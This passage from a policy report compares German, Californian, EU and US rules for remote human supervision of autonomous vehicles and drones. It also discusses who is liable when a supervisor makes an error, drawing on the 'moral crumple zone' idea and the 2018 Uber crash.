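Remote driving is covered by a separate ordinance of 16 July 2025, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025). It took effect on 1 December 2025 and allows trials for five years, according to the law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Germany* describes a human driver who controls the vehicle from a control centre while following the traffic live through cameras and sensors. This job is far more demanding than the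 technical supervisor's, and it exposes the vehicle to every problem of a delayed link.

California regulates the person in more detail. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to train and certify remote assistants for each type of request. Remote drivers also need a state permit, three years with a licence and a nearly clean driving record. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends these requirements to commercial services. The department proposed a permit for assistants too, but dropped it from the final rule, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

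Some of the requirements are light. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) states that a foreign driving licence is enough. The law limits the hours of remote drivers of heavy trucks but not those of remote drivers of cars, although the state limits ordinary taxi drivers to 12 hours' driving a day. Companies have to explain how they decide the number of assistants on duty, but the regulations set no minimum.

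The training rules require test drivers on board to practise recovering from hazardous situations, but do not require this of remote drivers and assistants. Their requirements cover the driving system, the tools and when to pass a problem to someone else.

The regulations require both kinds of remote worker to be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its lane and keep it there. This ability is close to the red button Cummings asked for, but a supervisor could also use it to stop needlessly on a busy road, and the regulations don't specify when it should be used.

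California's rules for emergency services reduce the number of decisions supervisors have to make. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. After officials mark an area as closed, a company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) warns that a company could lose its permit if its vehicles violate a closure. One message can replace hundreds of separate requests if the cars can still get out.

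The person answering the phone must also have situation awareness of the vehicle. A company can meet the 30-second limit by hiring enough staff, but understanding the scene may take longer than picking up the phone. Inspectors would need to check the quality of the answers as well as the waiting time.

Companies applying to run driverless vehicles must give their average and maximum latency and explain how they tested for it. They must also report each "immobilization", defined as a stop after which someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it away, in person or remotely. That definition would have covered only about 4% of the long stops during the San Francisco power cut, so most of the delays that remote assistants had to deal with would have gone unreported.

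Commercial services do not have to report hard braking, because that requirement applies only to vehicles with testing permits. A remote assistant could therefore order a robotaxi to stop abruptly without the state routinely receiving a record of it.

Parts of California's system are still changing. The Teamsters union has sued over the rules for heavy driverless trucks (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*). A new state law will fine companies whose vehicles block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). Companies would not be fined for a 20-minute obstruction, though a delay that long could kill a patient. According to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), the maximum fine is $10,000 and the law requires stronger operator support from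 2028.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the danger of relying on them too much, override them and stop them. For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act makes exceptions to this rule for some police and border work.

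The article does not apply directly to cars, drones or ships, because the Act leaves them to existing EU safety laws. Lawmakers must take the article's requirements into account when they update those laws. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

Drone companies in the United States are still waiting for Part 108, a general rule on flights beyond the operator's sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed the rule in August 2025. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that it was still under federal review, four days before the legal deadline. Until a final rule takes effect, small-drone operators generally need a waiver for such flights, and a named remote pilot is responsible for each flight.

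Under the proposal, drones would largely fly themselves. The company would appoint an operations supervisor and flight coordinators, who would oversee the drones but would not need a pilot's certificate. This would shift more of the responsibility to the company and make the software for avoiding other aircraft more important. Ryan notes that a federal audit found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

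### Who answers for a supervisor's error

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that blaming the operator similarly protects the technology and its maker. One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which public attention focused more on the pilots than on the automation that had confused them.

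An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, although it had designed Vasquez's job. Vasquez, who was at fault for not watching the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

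A remote assistant has even less control than Vasquez had. The company decides what the assistant is asked, which cameras are available, what the time targets are and what the car does with the answer. Even so, a trade publication quickly blamed human error for the school bus case in Austin. Waymo's policy of immediately decertifying agents may protect the public, but it also means that the individual agent faces the first consequence.

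An injured person can often sue the company anyway. American employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, although a claim can be more complicated if the agent works for an outside vendor, as some of Waymo's do. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable without proof of fault and must also insure the technical supervisor.

California's main sanctions fall on companies too. Police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no set penalty, according to the Assembly's briefing. The state can now restrict a fleet without banning it altogether. Kelety (2026) reported in November, in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, that the department had barred Waymo's cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents.

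Koopman and the law professor William Widen go further, proposing that courts judge a computer driver by the standard of a careful human driver and hold the manufacturer responsible when it falls short. Someone hurt by a car that passed a school bus would have to show that a careful driver would have stopped, rather than find the defect in the software, which might take expensive experts and access to the company's code.

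Applied to remote assistance, the proposal would mean that the injured person would not have to prove whether the agent or the software made the decisive mistake. Companies would have to pay even for a careless worker's error. They could object to this, but they select and train the worker, and they are better placed than anyone else to build a vehicle that tolerates a wrong answer. An agent who worked drunk or deliberately caused a crash could still be held personally responsible.

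Who pays for injuries also affects overreaction. Fear of personal blame can lead supervisors to make needless stops. A company that pays for injuries from both needless stops and missed emergencies has a reason to find out which kind is more common and change the system accordingly.
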